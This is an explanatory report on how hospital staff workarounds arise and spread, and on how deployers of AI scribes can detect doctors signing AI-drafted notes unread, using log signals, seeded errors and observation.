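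Nurses also believed that managers tolerated workarounds but would not defend a nurse whose workaround went wrong. That may be why one nurse, whom the researcher had seen using workarounds, denied using them in a private interview but agreed in a group discussion that they were a normal part of the job.

### When a workaround helps

Some of these workarounds protected patients. Nurses often left the computer outside the room of an infectious patient, because wheeling it in could spread resistant bacteria to other patients. This made it harder to check the medicine against the record, so they found other ways, such as having a colleague stand at the door and read the record aloud while the nurse prepared the medicine.

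A workaround can also get a useful answer out of awkward software. Blijleven and colleagues cite earlier research on doctors who order the wrong drug so that the alert will suggest the right one. They also mention staff who override alerts to get urgent medicine to a patient quickly.

There is little evidence that workarounds benefit patients. In their 2013 review, Debono and colleagues found no studies that had measured a benefit to patient safety, and one that had linked skipped identity checks to errors with intravenous medicines. But benefits are hard to measure, because a patient who gets the right drug on time thanks to a workaround looks like any other patient in the records. Whether a workaround helps may depend mostly on the reason for it. The 2025 paper by Debono and colleagues cites later research by Tucker and others suggesting that workarounds for faults such as missing supplies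 can lead to better outcomes, while those meant to avoid a process are associated with worse ones.

The best documented case of helpful improvisation with AI tools comes from Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Its Sepsis Watch system estimates the risk that an emergency patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within the next four hours. A specialist nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches the estimates on a tablet, reads the charts of patients at high risk and phones the emergency doctor. The nurse may never have met the doctor or seen the patient.

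For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors. Doctors found the calls disruptive. One complained that a call came about an hour after every order for blood cultures, when the doctor was already thinking about infection. Nurses found their own ways to make the calls more welcome. One would mention the patient's symptoms and the tests already done, to show that this was not "a cold call".

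Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, describe this as repair work because the new tool had disrupted working relationships that somebody then had to mend. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Most of this wasn't a workaround, since the nurses were following procedure when they called.

Nurses told Sandhu that they often waited for more information to appear in the chart before they felt confident enough to phone. Doctors probably take a better-informed call more seriously, but the system is meant to warn them early, and waiting uses up some of the four hours. The interviews don't show how long nurses waited or whether any patient was worse off.

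Repair work can also make it hard to judge the tool. According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, hospital managers thought Sepsis Watch had greatly improved care. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from the nurses' calls keeping sepsis on doctors' minds, rather than from the alerts themselves. If so, a hospital that bought the software without assigning nurses to make the calls might benefit much less.

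### Fixing the problem and telling nobody

A workaround is more likely to last if it works and the people who could fix the underlying problem never hear about it. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) measured how often nurses pass on information about such problems. They watched 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine American hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses met 166 problems that got in the way of a task, such as missing medicines, broken equipment or incomplete orders.

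For 93% of the problems, nurses did what they needed to carry on and took no further action, even though simply drawing someone's attention to the problem would have counted. One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit, enough for colleagues too. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever was supposed to supply the linen had no reason to change anything.

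Coping with avoidable failures took up 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which left the nurses less time to pursue the causes. Nine out of ten of those observed for a full shift already stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes, to finish caring for their patients. Seven of nine nurses interviewed said they felt gratified when they got round an obstacle. Most thought their manager expected them to cope alone. One said that nurses on the floor used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying".

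Failure to report faults is the best measured step in the spread of workarounds, though the evidence mainly concerns missing supplies and information, not skipped checks. Unlike a nurse who reports missing linen, one who reports that the wristbands won't scan may have to explain how patients have been getting their medicines, so an even larger share of these faults could go unreported.

Reporting the fault doesn't always stop a workaround from becoming routine. Hospital staff in the barcode study had often reported the causes of their workarounds, and committees had discussed them. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* (2024) describes how poor practice becomes normal if nobody comes to harm, even when staff report failing equipment or omitted safety procedures.

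### How colleagues and newcomers pick it up

Blijleven and colleagues recorded about 200 hours of video of 47 doctors, nurses and clerks at work and in interviews. They identified 15 reasons for workarounds. One, which they called social norms, was that staff copied a workaround from a colleague, or used one because a colleague asked or told them to. This is direct evidence of copying, but we can't tell from it what share of workarounds begin that way.

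Staff may copy a workaround without anyone explaining it to them. *'Broken hospital windows'* takes a theory from sociology, that visible disorder encourages more disorder, and applies it to hospitals. On this view, a new nurse who sees a row of taped barcodes could conclude that the ward doesn't take scanning very seriously. The paper proposes that the theory holds in health care but doesn't test it.

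Other workarounds need a second person's cooperation. The rules require two nurses to go to the bedside for some medicines, so a nurse who wants to go alone needs another nurse to sign as a witness without watching. One nurse told Debono and colleagues that a second nurse's willingness to do this showed trust and was "a kind of validation". A second nurse who insists on coming along is only following the rule, but might seem to be questioning the first nurse's competence.

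The 2013 review found that senior staff especially pass workarounds on to junior staff. The Australian pool nurses, experienced staff who cover gaps on different wards, said they adopted each ward's workarounds so as not to disrupt the team. Some nurses admired a ward that followed the policy strictly, but others pointed out that its nurses often worked through their breaks and went home late.

Newcomers may notice a loose practice because they have seen a stricter one, but they get used to it. An interviewee in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* recalled a clinician who, on joining the hospital, thought it odd how easily staff could obtain blood for transfusion. After a while, the clinician said, "you just accept" that this is how things work. Someone who trained there might never have found it odd.

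Once a workaround has become routine, staff may not realise that they are breaking a rule. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* raises this as a limitation of its research in community pharmacies, which relied on staff to report their own violations.

### How the risk comes to seem acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for a group's gradual acceptance of a practice it would once have rejected. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she expected to find managers who had knowingly ignored the rules, but records in the National Archives showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure.

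Engineers knew about a weakness in the rubber seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After each flight, they worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, and shuttles kept returning safely. NASA came to regard the weakness as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned against flying below 53°F, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

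A doctor who signs AI drafts unread and hears no complaints has much weaker grounds for a similar conclusion, because NASA's engineers at least looked for damage after every flight.

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook describes a related process he calls practical drift, in which practice slowly departs from the written procedure. He studies a 1994 accident over northern Iraq in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Nearly two years of investigation identified no culprit, and Snook concludes that everyone had behaved as one would expect. For oversight, drift is most dangerous when people elsewhere still rely on the written procedure, such as a pharmacist who assumes that a doctor has read the signed note.

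Both accounts are detailed case histories of disasters. They explain well how drift can happen but give little evidence of how often it leads to harm, because departments that drift for years without incident rarely have books written about them. In health care, *Adverse Moral Selection* (2026) summarises Banja's argument that serious departures from standards can persist for years, typically because of pressure to perform and rarely out of malice.

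### When managers come to rely on it

Managers may like the results of a workaround without asking how staff achieve them. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* (2026) restates an account that Amalberti and colleagues gave 20 years earlier. In that account, small departures from procedure occur in every safety-critical workplace, and team leaders and managers often think they improve efficiency. Under pressure, these departures become more common until staff accept them as normal. If the pressure eases, staff may return to the procedure, but if it continues, the workarounds become entrenched and larger ones may follow. The model is too general to predict how long a manager has before a workaround sets in.

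The Australian nurses described the same tolerance among their managers. Hospital policy on one ward allowed only permanent staff to hold the keys, but nurses said that managers would put a casual nurse in charge when it suited them. They said the casual nurse was then blamed if anything went wrong. Their managers might have described this differently.

A department might then plan its staffing around the time a workaround saves. This is an inference, because none of these studies traced a staffing decision back to a workaround. In an invented example, a doctor sees 12 patients a day and should spend two minutes checking the AI scribe's note for each. The doctor stops checking, which frees 24 minutes, and the clinic adds a 20-minute appointment. Checking all 13 notes would now take 26 minutes, but only 4 are free, so a doctor who went back to following the procedure would finish 22 minutes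 late every day.

By then, the official step may exist only in the record. Some of the Australian nurses gave medicines early and waited until the scheduled time to sign for them, so the record showed a punctual round. To prevent a second dose, they told each other which patients had already had their medicines. A pool nurse who missed that conversation would have had only the record to rely on. The software's support staff knew that the recorded times weren't always accurate. They could see what nurses had entered but had to infer what had happened on the ward.

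### Do differences between wards show that workarounds spread?

If staff learn workarounds from the people around them, wards in the same hospital should develop different habits. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a survey at two children's hospitals that fits this prediction. Staff at the two hospitals reported similar levels of rule-breaking when giving medicines, but units within them differed. In routine conditions, staff on the units for blood disorders, cancer and transplants reported more violations of the patient identity check than staff in intensive care or on general wards. Reported violations of the rules for documentation and for comparing the medicine with the record didn't differ between units.

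The same pattern could arise without copying, if each nurse decided independently to skip the check. Children with cancer may stay for weeks or keep coming back, so the nurses know them by sight and may see little point in checking a wristband. The 2013 review mentions this explanation for long-term care wards, where skipped identity checks were also more common.

To measure spread, researchers would need to know when each person first used a workaround and whom they worked with before that. Pool nurses, who move between wards, would make good subjects because researchers could watch the same nurse on a strict ward, then a lax one, then the strict one again. A nurse whose habits changed with each move would be responding to the ward. None of the studies above followed a workaround from person to person in this way, and the two on Sepsis Watch examined how nurses made an AI tool work, not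 how their methods spread.

### What an AI tool changes

The barcode system was meant to make medicines safer, and it slowed nurses down. Hospitals often buy an AI scribe to save time, so managers expect a saving and have less reason to be suspicious of a large one, even if part of it comes from skipped checks.

Targets can then rise to fill the time. In the American hospital network described earlier, doctors with an AI scribe saw more patients, which leaves less time to add checks later. Modi (2026) argues more generally in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that AI decision support changes workflows, incentives and who has authority to decide, and that burnout becomes more likely unless the organisation redesigns the work to match.

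AI errors are also harder to report than missing linen, because a wrong draft doesn't interrupt the work. Of the failures Tucker and Edmondson observed, 86% interrupted the nurses' work, so the nurses at least knew there was something to report.

An update to an AI tool could make a borrowed workaround out of date without anyone realising. Suppose an AI scribe often confuses drug names but gets everything else right. A doctor posts in the department's chat group that it is enough to check the medication list. That is reasonable advice for a busy day, and it can reach forty colleagues in a minute. Then the supplier updates the model, which stops confusing drug names but begins to drop the word "not" from descriptions of symptoms. The notes look the same as before. Doctors who joined after the message have learned to check only the medication list without learning why, so they have no reason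 to change.

This example is hypothetical, and updates and chat groups could just as well discourage the workaround. An update might remove the fault that made it attractive. A warning about the missing "not" can also spread through a chat group as fast as the shortcut did, provided somebody in the department still reads whole notes.

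## How can a deployer detect workarounds early?

If forty doctors learn from a chat group to check only the medication list in an AI scribe's notes, their manager may not hear about it until a patient is harmed. To find out sooner, the deployer can study the scribe's logs, plant errors in its drafts, or have someone watch the doctors work and talk to them. Logs take the least effort because the software already produces them. But they are easy to misread, so they are most useful for showing where the other methods are worth the effort.

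### Five signals in the logs

To detect workarounds early, a deployer should log the AI's draft, the signed note and the time of each step. Cho and colleagues could compare drafts with finished notes because the record system's audit trail had kept both. A deployer can calculate five signals from data like these.

| Signal | Workaround it can reveal | Innocent explanation | Workaround it misses |
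|---|---|---|---|
| A long note signed soon after the doctor opens it | Signing before reading | The doctor had already read the draft on another screen | Leaving the note open unread, then signing |
| One person leaves many drafts unedited | Approving drafts unread | Simple visits and good drafts | Changing one word in each note |
| Many approvals close together | Approving in batches | The doctor reads each note after the visit and signs them all in the evening | Signing unread notes one at a time |
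| One reason given for most overrides | Choosing the first reason in the menu | A single fault causes most of the overrides | Varying the reasons, or having a chatbot write them |
| The number of drafts doesn't match the number of patients | Moving to an unapproved tool (too few drafts) or redrafting until a warning disappears (too many) | Some patients refuse recording, or noise spoils a draft | Running the approved scribe, then pasting in a chatbot's text |

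At 250 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 96 seconds to read. A doctor who first opens it ten seconds before signing can't have read it all. The log needs to record when the doctor opened the note as well as when the draft appeared. Otherwise, a doctor who leaves twenty notes until the evening and signs each in ten seconds will seem to have spent hours on them.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest average review time per case as one indicator of whether oversight is real. But an average can hide skipped checks. A doctor who spends five minutes on one note and five seconds on each of nine others averages about 35 seconds per note, which could also be the average of a doctor who skims all ten. Counting the notes that doctors signed too fast to have read is more useful.

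Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many AI scribe notes doctors leave unedited and how many they edit heavily, so that a hospital notices early if doctors become less vigilant. A high share of unedited notes doesn't by itself show that doctors are less vigilant, because the drafts may be good.

A change in the share of unedited notes is more informative. If the share rises across a whole department in the week of a software update, the drafts may have improved. If it doubles for one doctor and stays level for everyone else, that doctor may have a busier clinic or simpler cases, or may have got into the habit of not reading the drafts.

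A rise in the share of notes a doctor leaves unedited could also be chance. Suppose each of 30 doctors signs 20 AI-drafted notes a week and normally leaves three of them (15%) unedited. Each doctor will leave six or more unedited by chance in about 7% of weeks. So in a typical week, about two of the 30 doctors will seem to have at least doubled their rate although nothing has changed.

How much clinicians delete also depends on the section of the note. In the notes that Cho and colleagues studied, clinicians deleted an average of about 19 everyday terms from the history of the patient's illness but only about three from the physical examination. A fair comparison therefore uses the same section each time.

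Comparing drafts with the appointment list can also expose a shared login, if one doctor's name is on more notes than that doctor had patients. The comparison is a weaker test for shadow AI. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) recommend supplementing an organisation's records with evidence from employees, because official figures may miss unofficial AI use.

None of the five signals would reliably find the forty doctors who check only the medication list, because these doctors open each note, spend time on it and correct any wrong drug names. After the update that stops the scribe from confusing drugs, they would leave more notes unedited, and an analyst might conclude that the drafts had improved.

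### Reconstructing the steps

Process mining uses an event log to work out how people actually did a piece of work. Each entry in the log needs at least a case (such as one patient's visit), an activity and a time, and many logs also name the person. The software groups the entries by case, puts them in time order and counts the different sequences.

A doctor using an AI scribe might normally open each draft note, edit it and sign it. If doctors signed 300 drafts in a month without opening them, process mining would reveal the pattern, even though each signature looks normal by itself.

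Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, in *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (2021), tested how well this works in hospitals. They identified 51 workarounds at five Dutch healthcare organisations by watching and interviewing staff. Then, with staff at a sixth hospital, they chose eight workarounds that seemed feasible to trace in its data.

One of them concerned vital signs, such as heart rate, which nurses were supposed to measure before the doctor's 9 a.m. visit and enter immediately. The system stored the time of measurement, which the nurse typed in, and the time of entry, which it logged automatically. In one case the measurement time was 8:00 and the entry time was 11:04. Nurses said they were rushed before the visit and didn't have enough portable computers around 9 a.m. The log can't confirm the 8:00 measurement time, because the nurse typed it in.

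Another workaround looked normal in each individual entry. In an emergency, nurses at the hospital could order a drug once without a doctor, but some did so when there was no emergency. The system didn't record whether there was an emergency, so Beerepoot and colleagues compared wards and flagged those where one-time orders made up an unusually large share of all medication orders. A ward with sicker patients might also have a high share, but nurses at this hospital said they used one-time orders when the doctor was away or wouldn't enter the prescription.

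A third example shows how a log can make good practice look bad. Hospital staff were supposed to check patients for malnutrition after admission, but they sometimes did it while patients were still waiting, to save the ward nurses time. A manager who counted only the checks done after admission would have concluded that these patients had not been checked.

The study is good evidence that a hospital can track workarounds it already knows about. It is weaker evidence that logs will reveal new ones, since the researchers had learned what to look for by watching and asking. They also don't report how often a flagged case was a false alarm. *SWORD Extractor*, by van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers, presents a newer tool that may help with discovery by guiding users without much technical experience through finding possible workarounds in a log. Someone still has to ask staff what happened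 in the cases it finds.

Logs are particularly good for following a workaround over time, which is hard to do with interviews. *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) tracked ten workarounds in health care. Some stayed stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously, so a hospital that measured them only once could easily misjudge them.

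They also found that people seemed to adopt workarounds when they needed them, rather than as a group after one person had discovered them. This is evidence against the idea that workarounds spread mainly by copying. If a signal suddenly rises across a whole ward, the deployer should probably look for a new obstacle before looking for a person whom others have copied.

### Planting errors on purpose

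A log can show that a doctor had too little time to read a note, but not whether a doctor with enough time would have noticed a mistake in it. Deployers can test this directly with seeded errors, which are mistakes they deliberately place in drafts. Seeding an error outside the medication list could also identify the doctors who read only that list.

Airports have long used this method with baggage screeners. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of 1 to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake item.

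Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who found more of the fake items were more likely to find the real ones. But the fake items were easier to find than the real ones, which screeners found in 79% of the covert tests. Similarly, doctors who catch 90% of seeded errors may catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

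Seeded errors have to be plausible. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 airport test images. They judged about a third of such images to have visible flaws or show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The paper warns that screeners might look for signs of a fake rather than for dangerous items.

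The same could happen with an AI scribe if every seeded error were as absurd as Draft One's squirrel sentences. It would be better to copy the kinds of mistakes the hospital has already found in its own drafts, including omissions.

The seeded error also has to be removed before it can harm anyone. When the doctor signs, the scribe could hold the note back, point out the seeded error, restore the original text and ask for a fresh review. The original draft may contain real errors, and a doctor who has just found the seeded one may assume that the rest is fine. If the doctor hasn't signed within an hour, the scribe could restore the text anyway. It would also have to prevent copying until then, because it couldn't correct text that the doctor had pasted elsewhere.

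Some risk would remain, because a doctor who has seen a wrong dose on the screen might repeat it to a nurse before signing the note. The hospital could avoid seeding errors in the doses of dangerous drugs, but then it would learn less about the mistakes that matter most. Using invented patients would be safer still, but doctors would know it was a test.

### What five seeded errors can show

If a doctor misses 40% of errors, the chance that they catch all of five seeded errors is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The hospital therefore has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one miss. This assumes that the errors are equally hard to spot and that finding one doesn't make the doctor more careful about the next.

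One miss is weak evidence against anyone, though, because good reviewers miss errors too.

| Share of errors the doctor misses | Chance of missing at least one of five | At least two | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 92% | 66% | 1% |
| 100% (signs everything unread) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Missing all five errors is the clearest sign that a doctor isn't reading the notes, rather than reading them and overlooking things. But a doctor who reads the notes could also miss all five if the errors were very subtle. The hospital could first test the errors on a few doctors who have plenty of time, and drop any that most of them miss.

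A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a substantial miss rate. If a doctor catches all 20 seeded errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, since a doctor with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that a doctor misses fewer than 5% of errors, the hospital would need to seed 59 errors and the doctor would have to catch them all.

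Airport screeners see enough bags to produce numbers like these, but doctors write far fewer notes. Buser and colleagues found that a screener's score needed about 100 tests to be reliable enough for a first impression, and an average of 214 to reach the minimum they recommend when the score has consequences for the screener. At five seeded errors every two months, a doctor would need more than three years to reach 100. The exact numbers would differ for doctors, but five errors each are clearly too few to rank them or decide their bonuses.

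The hospital can learn more by pooling the results. If 30 doctors get five seeded errors each and together miss 60 of the 150, the department's miss rate is 40%, give or take roughly 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the department has a serious problem, though it doesn't show who is responsible.

### Consent, and how long the effect lasts

The hospital can tell staff that it seeds errors without telling them when. The airport screeners knew that the system was testing them. The hospital could agree the rules with staff representatives in advance, including what happens to the results. Because the tests alter drafts of patients' notes, someone responsible for patient safety should approve the method before testing starts.

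Seeded errors may also make people more careful. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people more often miss things that rarely appear, and fake items appear more often than real ones. A doctor who signs notes without reading them would also learn about some of the errors they missed. Wu, Ziems and colleagues argue more generally that staff need enough exposure to AI failures to keep their checking skills current.

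It isn't clear how long any gain would last. Airport screeners found a growing share of the fake items over the four years, reaching about 90%. But Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had started to recognise the images, since the airport may have replaced as few as 10% of them a year. The tests also never stopped, so the data can't show whether vigilance falls when testing ends.

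The evidence is limited even for a single shift. European rules limit X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time to prevent performance from declining, but little is known about how performance changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. A hospital should probably assume that any benefit from the tests fades when they stop, and keep seeding new errors at a low rate.

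### What only people can find

In the barcode research by Koppel and colleagues, override logs helped identify only three of the 15 types of workaround. Observation helped identify 13, as did an exercise in which a hospital team listed ways the process could fail. Staff meetings helped identify ten, and interviews six.

The workarounds that each method missed are more revealing than the totals. Only observers discovered that nurses left the cart, with its on-screen alerts, in the corridor. The nurses may have seen this as just a way to deal with a bulky cart. Only the team exercise identified nurses giving the next dose without checking whether the order had changed. An observer would have seen a nurse give a tablet in the normal way and would not have known that there was a new order to check.

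The same was true of the reasons for the workarounds. Only the observers noticed that noise on the ward could drown out the scanner. Understaffing came up in interviews and the team exercise, but it is hard to see by watching a single nurse. The logs contained explanations that observers had neither seen nor heard, and helped the researchers decide what to observe and ask about next.

This wasn't a fair contest between the methods, because the researchers used them at different hospitals and for different lengths of time.

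An observer watching doctors use an AI scribe could notice one dictating into a private phone, which the scribe's log wouldn't include. An interview might reveal the chat-group message about the medication list, which an observer would probably never see. Asking what the doctor would tell a new colleague to do on a busy day may work better than asking "Do you read every note?", because the first question presents the shortcut as useful knowledge.

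### Does monitoring drive workarounds out of sight?

Any of these methods could lead people to hide their workarounds. A doctor who hears that the hospital flags fast signatures can open a note, see a patient and sign ten minutes later without reading it. Some of the nurses in the Norwegian barcode study said they were scanning because observers were present. People who fear punishment may also stop talking to the researchers and managers who could help them.

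Staff have reason to worry about who sees the data. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021) uses the example of a hospital that wants to share some of its data with other organisations, and whose information system records which staff member carried out each activity. A log that a hospital keeps to protect patients can easily become a record of each employee's working day.

The objection is strong if the hospital uses the signals to punish people, but weaker if a signal leads only to a conversation about the work. Beerepoot and colleagues collected no data on individual employees, and nurses explained to them why they used one-time orders and entered vital signs late. This suggests that a hospital can learn a lot without knowing who did what, though the nurses may not have told the researchers everything.

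One doctor who signs everything without reading it can go unnoticed in the figures for a team of 30. As a compromise, a small group outside the doctors' line of management could see names, while managers see only totals.

Using several measures also makes workarounds harder to hide. If doctors start taking longer to sign but still miss as many seeded errors, they may have learned to wait instead of read. If use of the approved scribe falls soon after monitoring begins, some doctors may have moved to a tool the hospital can't monitor. If so, the monitoring has made things worse, and the hospital should find out what staff are afraid of before collecting more data.

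### A proposed plan for the first 90 days

The following plan is an untested proposal, and its thresholds are starting points for a hospital to adjust. It is for a department where 30 doctors each sign about 20 AI-drafted notes a week. That is close to the median in the California pilot, which was 169 notes per doctor in two months.

Before starting, the hospital confirms that the system stores drafts, signed notes and when doctors open and sign them. The hospital also tells staff what it will record, who will see the records and that it will deliberately insert errors. Doctors, nurses and IT staff also spend an afternoon listing ways the checking could fail, as the team in the barcode study did.

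In **days 1 to 30**, the department collects a baseline. An analyst calculates the five log signals for each doctor, but nobody acts on them yet. The department sets aside time for each doctor to rate ten drafts on each of two days, as Taylor and colleagues asked their doctors to do. An observer spends two hours with each of six randomly chosen doctors.

Someone other than the author also compares 100 signed notes with recordings of the visits before the system deletes the recordings. This takes about 17 hours at ten minutes a note. It is worth the time because doctors may adopt workarounds in the first week, and those workarounds would then look normal in a baseline made only from logs.

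**Monitoring runs from day 31 to day 90.** Over these two months, the scribe seeds five errors per doctor, in about 3% of each doctor's notes. This is similar to the share of bags with fake items at the airport. Every week, the analyst calculates the log signals and compares them with these thresholds.

| Signal | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Signing speed | A doctor signs a quarter of the week's notes in less than a quarter of the time needed to read them |
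| Unedited notes | A doctor's share is at least double that doctor's own baseline |
| Bursts | A doctor signs ten notes within five minutes without having opened them earlier |
| Override reasons | One reason accounts for more than 80% of the department's overrides |
| Use | A doctor's drafts per patient fall below half of the baseline, or rise above one and a half times the baseline |
| Seeded errors | A doctor misses all five, or the department misses more than 40% |

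A nurse, a doctor from another department, the analyst and the person who manages the scribe software meet for half an hour a week. Beerepoot and colleagues worked with a similar mix of hospital staff. Only these four see names. They first look for innocent explanations, such as a software update, a change of clinic or a broken microphone.

The group sends an observer to the department if a log signal stays over its threshold for two weeks in a row without an explanation, if one doctor crosses two thresholds in the same week, or if the seeded errors cross their threshold. Waiting for a second week prevents many false alarms. In the earlier example, two of the 30 doctors doubled their share of unedited notes by chance in a typical week. Under the two-week rule, chance would cause only about one needless visit for this signal over the two months.

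The observer also visits one randomly chosen doctor a week, so that a visit doesn't mark anyone as a suspect. Each visit lasts about two hours and covers everything between the end of a consultation and the signature. The observer asks what gets in the way of reading the notes.

A dangerous error in a signed note shouldn't wait for the weekly meeting. The patient's doctor corrects the record the same day, and the group checks whether other notes contain the same error.

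At the end of the 90 days, someone compares another 100 signed notes with their recordings. The samples are small, so only a large change in the error rate is meaningful. If serious errors have become much more common while the log signals have stayed normal, doctors may be using a workaround that doesn't appear in the logs, and the observer should spend more time in the department.

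## What should change once a workaround is found?

Suppose the observer finds that most doctors in the department read only the medication list in an AI scribe's notes. The hospital could punish them, remove whatever keeps them from reading the rest, make the short check official, or stop using the scribe. The right choice depends on why the doctors skip the rest and what the short check misses.

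### Four responses and how to choose

Before punishing anyone, managers should ask whether a conscientious colleague with the same software, patients and time would have read the whole note. If most of the department takes the same shortcut, that colleague probably wouldn't have. Discipline makes more sense for a doctor who had the time, knew the rule and signed unread notes anyway. Even then, colleagues who hear about the discipline may stop telling observers what they do. Koppel and colleagues recommend continual coaching instead of punishment, and warn that repeating the rules or adding new ones may not reduce workarounds.

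The main advice is that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it. A hospital can test this by timing both. Relias Media's *Staff Workarounds Pose Medication Error Risk* describes a health system whose data showed many scans of the wrong patient. Nurses deliberately left the previous patient's details in the system because clearing them took too many clicks. A safety reminder would not have reduced the number of clicks. After removing a cause, the hospital should check whether the workaround has become rarer. If it hasn't, there may be another cause, or staff may be continuing out of habit.

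A workaround can become official procedure if it still catches the errors that the original step was meant to catch. The nurses who had a colleague read the record aloud at the door of an infectious patient's room were still comparing the medicine with the record, so a hospital could reasonably write that into its rules. Reading only the medication list fails this test if doctors miss dangerous errors planted elsewhere in the note. If the hospital adopts a shorter check, it should also change the statement that doctors sign to something like "medicines checked", so that a pharmacist knows not to rely on the rest of the note.

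Withdrawing the tool makes sense if it doesn't help once the hospital counts the work of checking and correcting its output. Suppose a scribe saves five minutes of typing per note, but a proper check takes three minutes and corrections take another three. Doctors would be a minute better off without it, and it seems to save time only because they skip the check. Wu, Ziems and colleagues argue that a gain should count only if it remains after subtracting all the review, rework and recovery from errors. The hospital should also compare the scribe's errors with those in notes that doctors write themselves. Withdrawing the scribe only for the kinds of visit it handles badly may be enough, but some doctors may then turn to a private chatbot.

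If the workaround could seriously hurt a patient this week, the hospital should suspend the riskiest use first and look for the cause afterwards.

### What happened when hospitals fixed the causes

Koppel and colleagues report that changes to software and policy reduced several workarounds at the hospitals they studied, but give no figures. Four later projects measured what happened to scanning.

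| Project | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| American burn unit | Smartphones that scan, staff briefings, each nurse's rate posted publicly | 33–58% of nurses met the scanning goal | 83% in the sixth month |
| One London ward | A nurse-led campaign with feedback and recognition | Under 20% of medicines scanned | Over 55% |
| Five wards in another project | Feedback to nurses | 15% scanned | 38% after 18 weeks |
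| Six Dutch wards | Single doses with barcodes, supplied centrally | 8.3% of patient identifications used the barcode | 13.6%, with 55.9% of medicines scanned |

The burn unit described by Thielges and colleagues made the clearest change to equipment. A phone is easier to take to the bedside than a cart. But the unit made all three changes in the same project, so we can't tell from the results how much the phones helped. In April and May 2024, the share of nurses who met the goal was 52% and 48%, about the same as before. It rose to 67–68% over the summer and reached 83% only in September.

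The London figures come from *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications*, which analysed 613,868 doses on five wards over 16 months. A senior nurse on one neurology ward ran the campaign, which involved recognising the colleagues who scanned most and discussing obstacles to scanning. Another neurology ward gave out a similar number of medicines but had no campaign, and its scanning rate fell from about 25% to 10%. Rates also fell on the other three wards. The campaign is therefore a likely cause of the improvement, though the researchers didn't assign wards at random and the pandemic disrupted the final months.

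The same study shows how a hospital could fix the wrong problem. When nurses didn't scan a medicine, they had to choose a reason from a menu. Over time, they most often chose "barcode unreadable", the first option on the menu. A manager who trusted the logged reasons might have replaced labels on a ward that needed more scanners.

Feedback alone may not be enough, because it can encourage nurses to scan but can't help when a packet has no barcode. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Raising the barcode* (2024), scanning in the five-ward project rose for six weeks and then levelled off for the remaining 12, far short of the 95% target.

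The Dutch project tackled that problem directly. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* reports that nurses still left 40.7% of medicines unscanned and rarely scanned wristbands. The share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, but the study had no comparison group, and some of the fall may have come from the new packaging rather than the scanning.

Posting each nurse's scanning rate also gives nurses a new reason to scan copied wristbands, so hospitals that do this should keep watching how nurses scan.

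None of the four projects changed how many patients each nurse looked after. In the Dutch observations by van der Veen and colleagues, staffing had the strongest association with workarounds. That makes it promising to change, but an association can't show how much a hospital would gain by hiring more nurses.

### Making it easier to check an AI draft

Deployers can improve the checking of AI drafts in five main ways. Some have been tested directly, while others are supported by related experiments or common sense.

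**Fewer but deeper checks** focus people's time on the content that could do most harm. Suppose 1,000 notes contain ten dangerous errors, eight of them in the medicines or the treatment plan. Doctors who skim everything and catch 30% of errors will find three of the ten on average. If they spend the same time on only the medicines and plan and catch 80% of the errors there, they will find more than six on average. But they will miss the two errors elsewhere, so someone should still read a random sample of notes in full, especially after a software update.

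Wu, Ziems and colleagues suggest deciding what deserves a deeper check by asking whether a qualified person can spot a failure, whether anyone can correct it before serious harm occurs, and how bad the consequences would be. A wrong dose is easy to spot by comparing it with the order, but it may be impossible to undo once the patient has taken it. However, the experiment with a simulated AI assistant suggests that people don't automatically look harder when they have less to check.

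**Linking each statement to its source**, as Abridge's scribe does, lets doctors check a note without relying on memory. AHRQ warns that clinicians who use scribes may remember less about a patient than if they had written the note themselves. The study of AI agents' traces was a small but direct test of linking. A display that combined evidence links with a list of requirements helped people find errors faster but not catch more of them. Links also can't show what a note leaves out.

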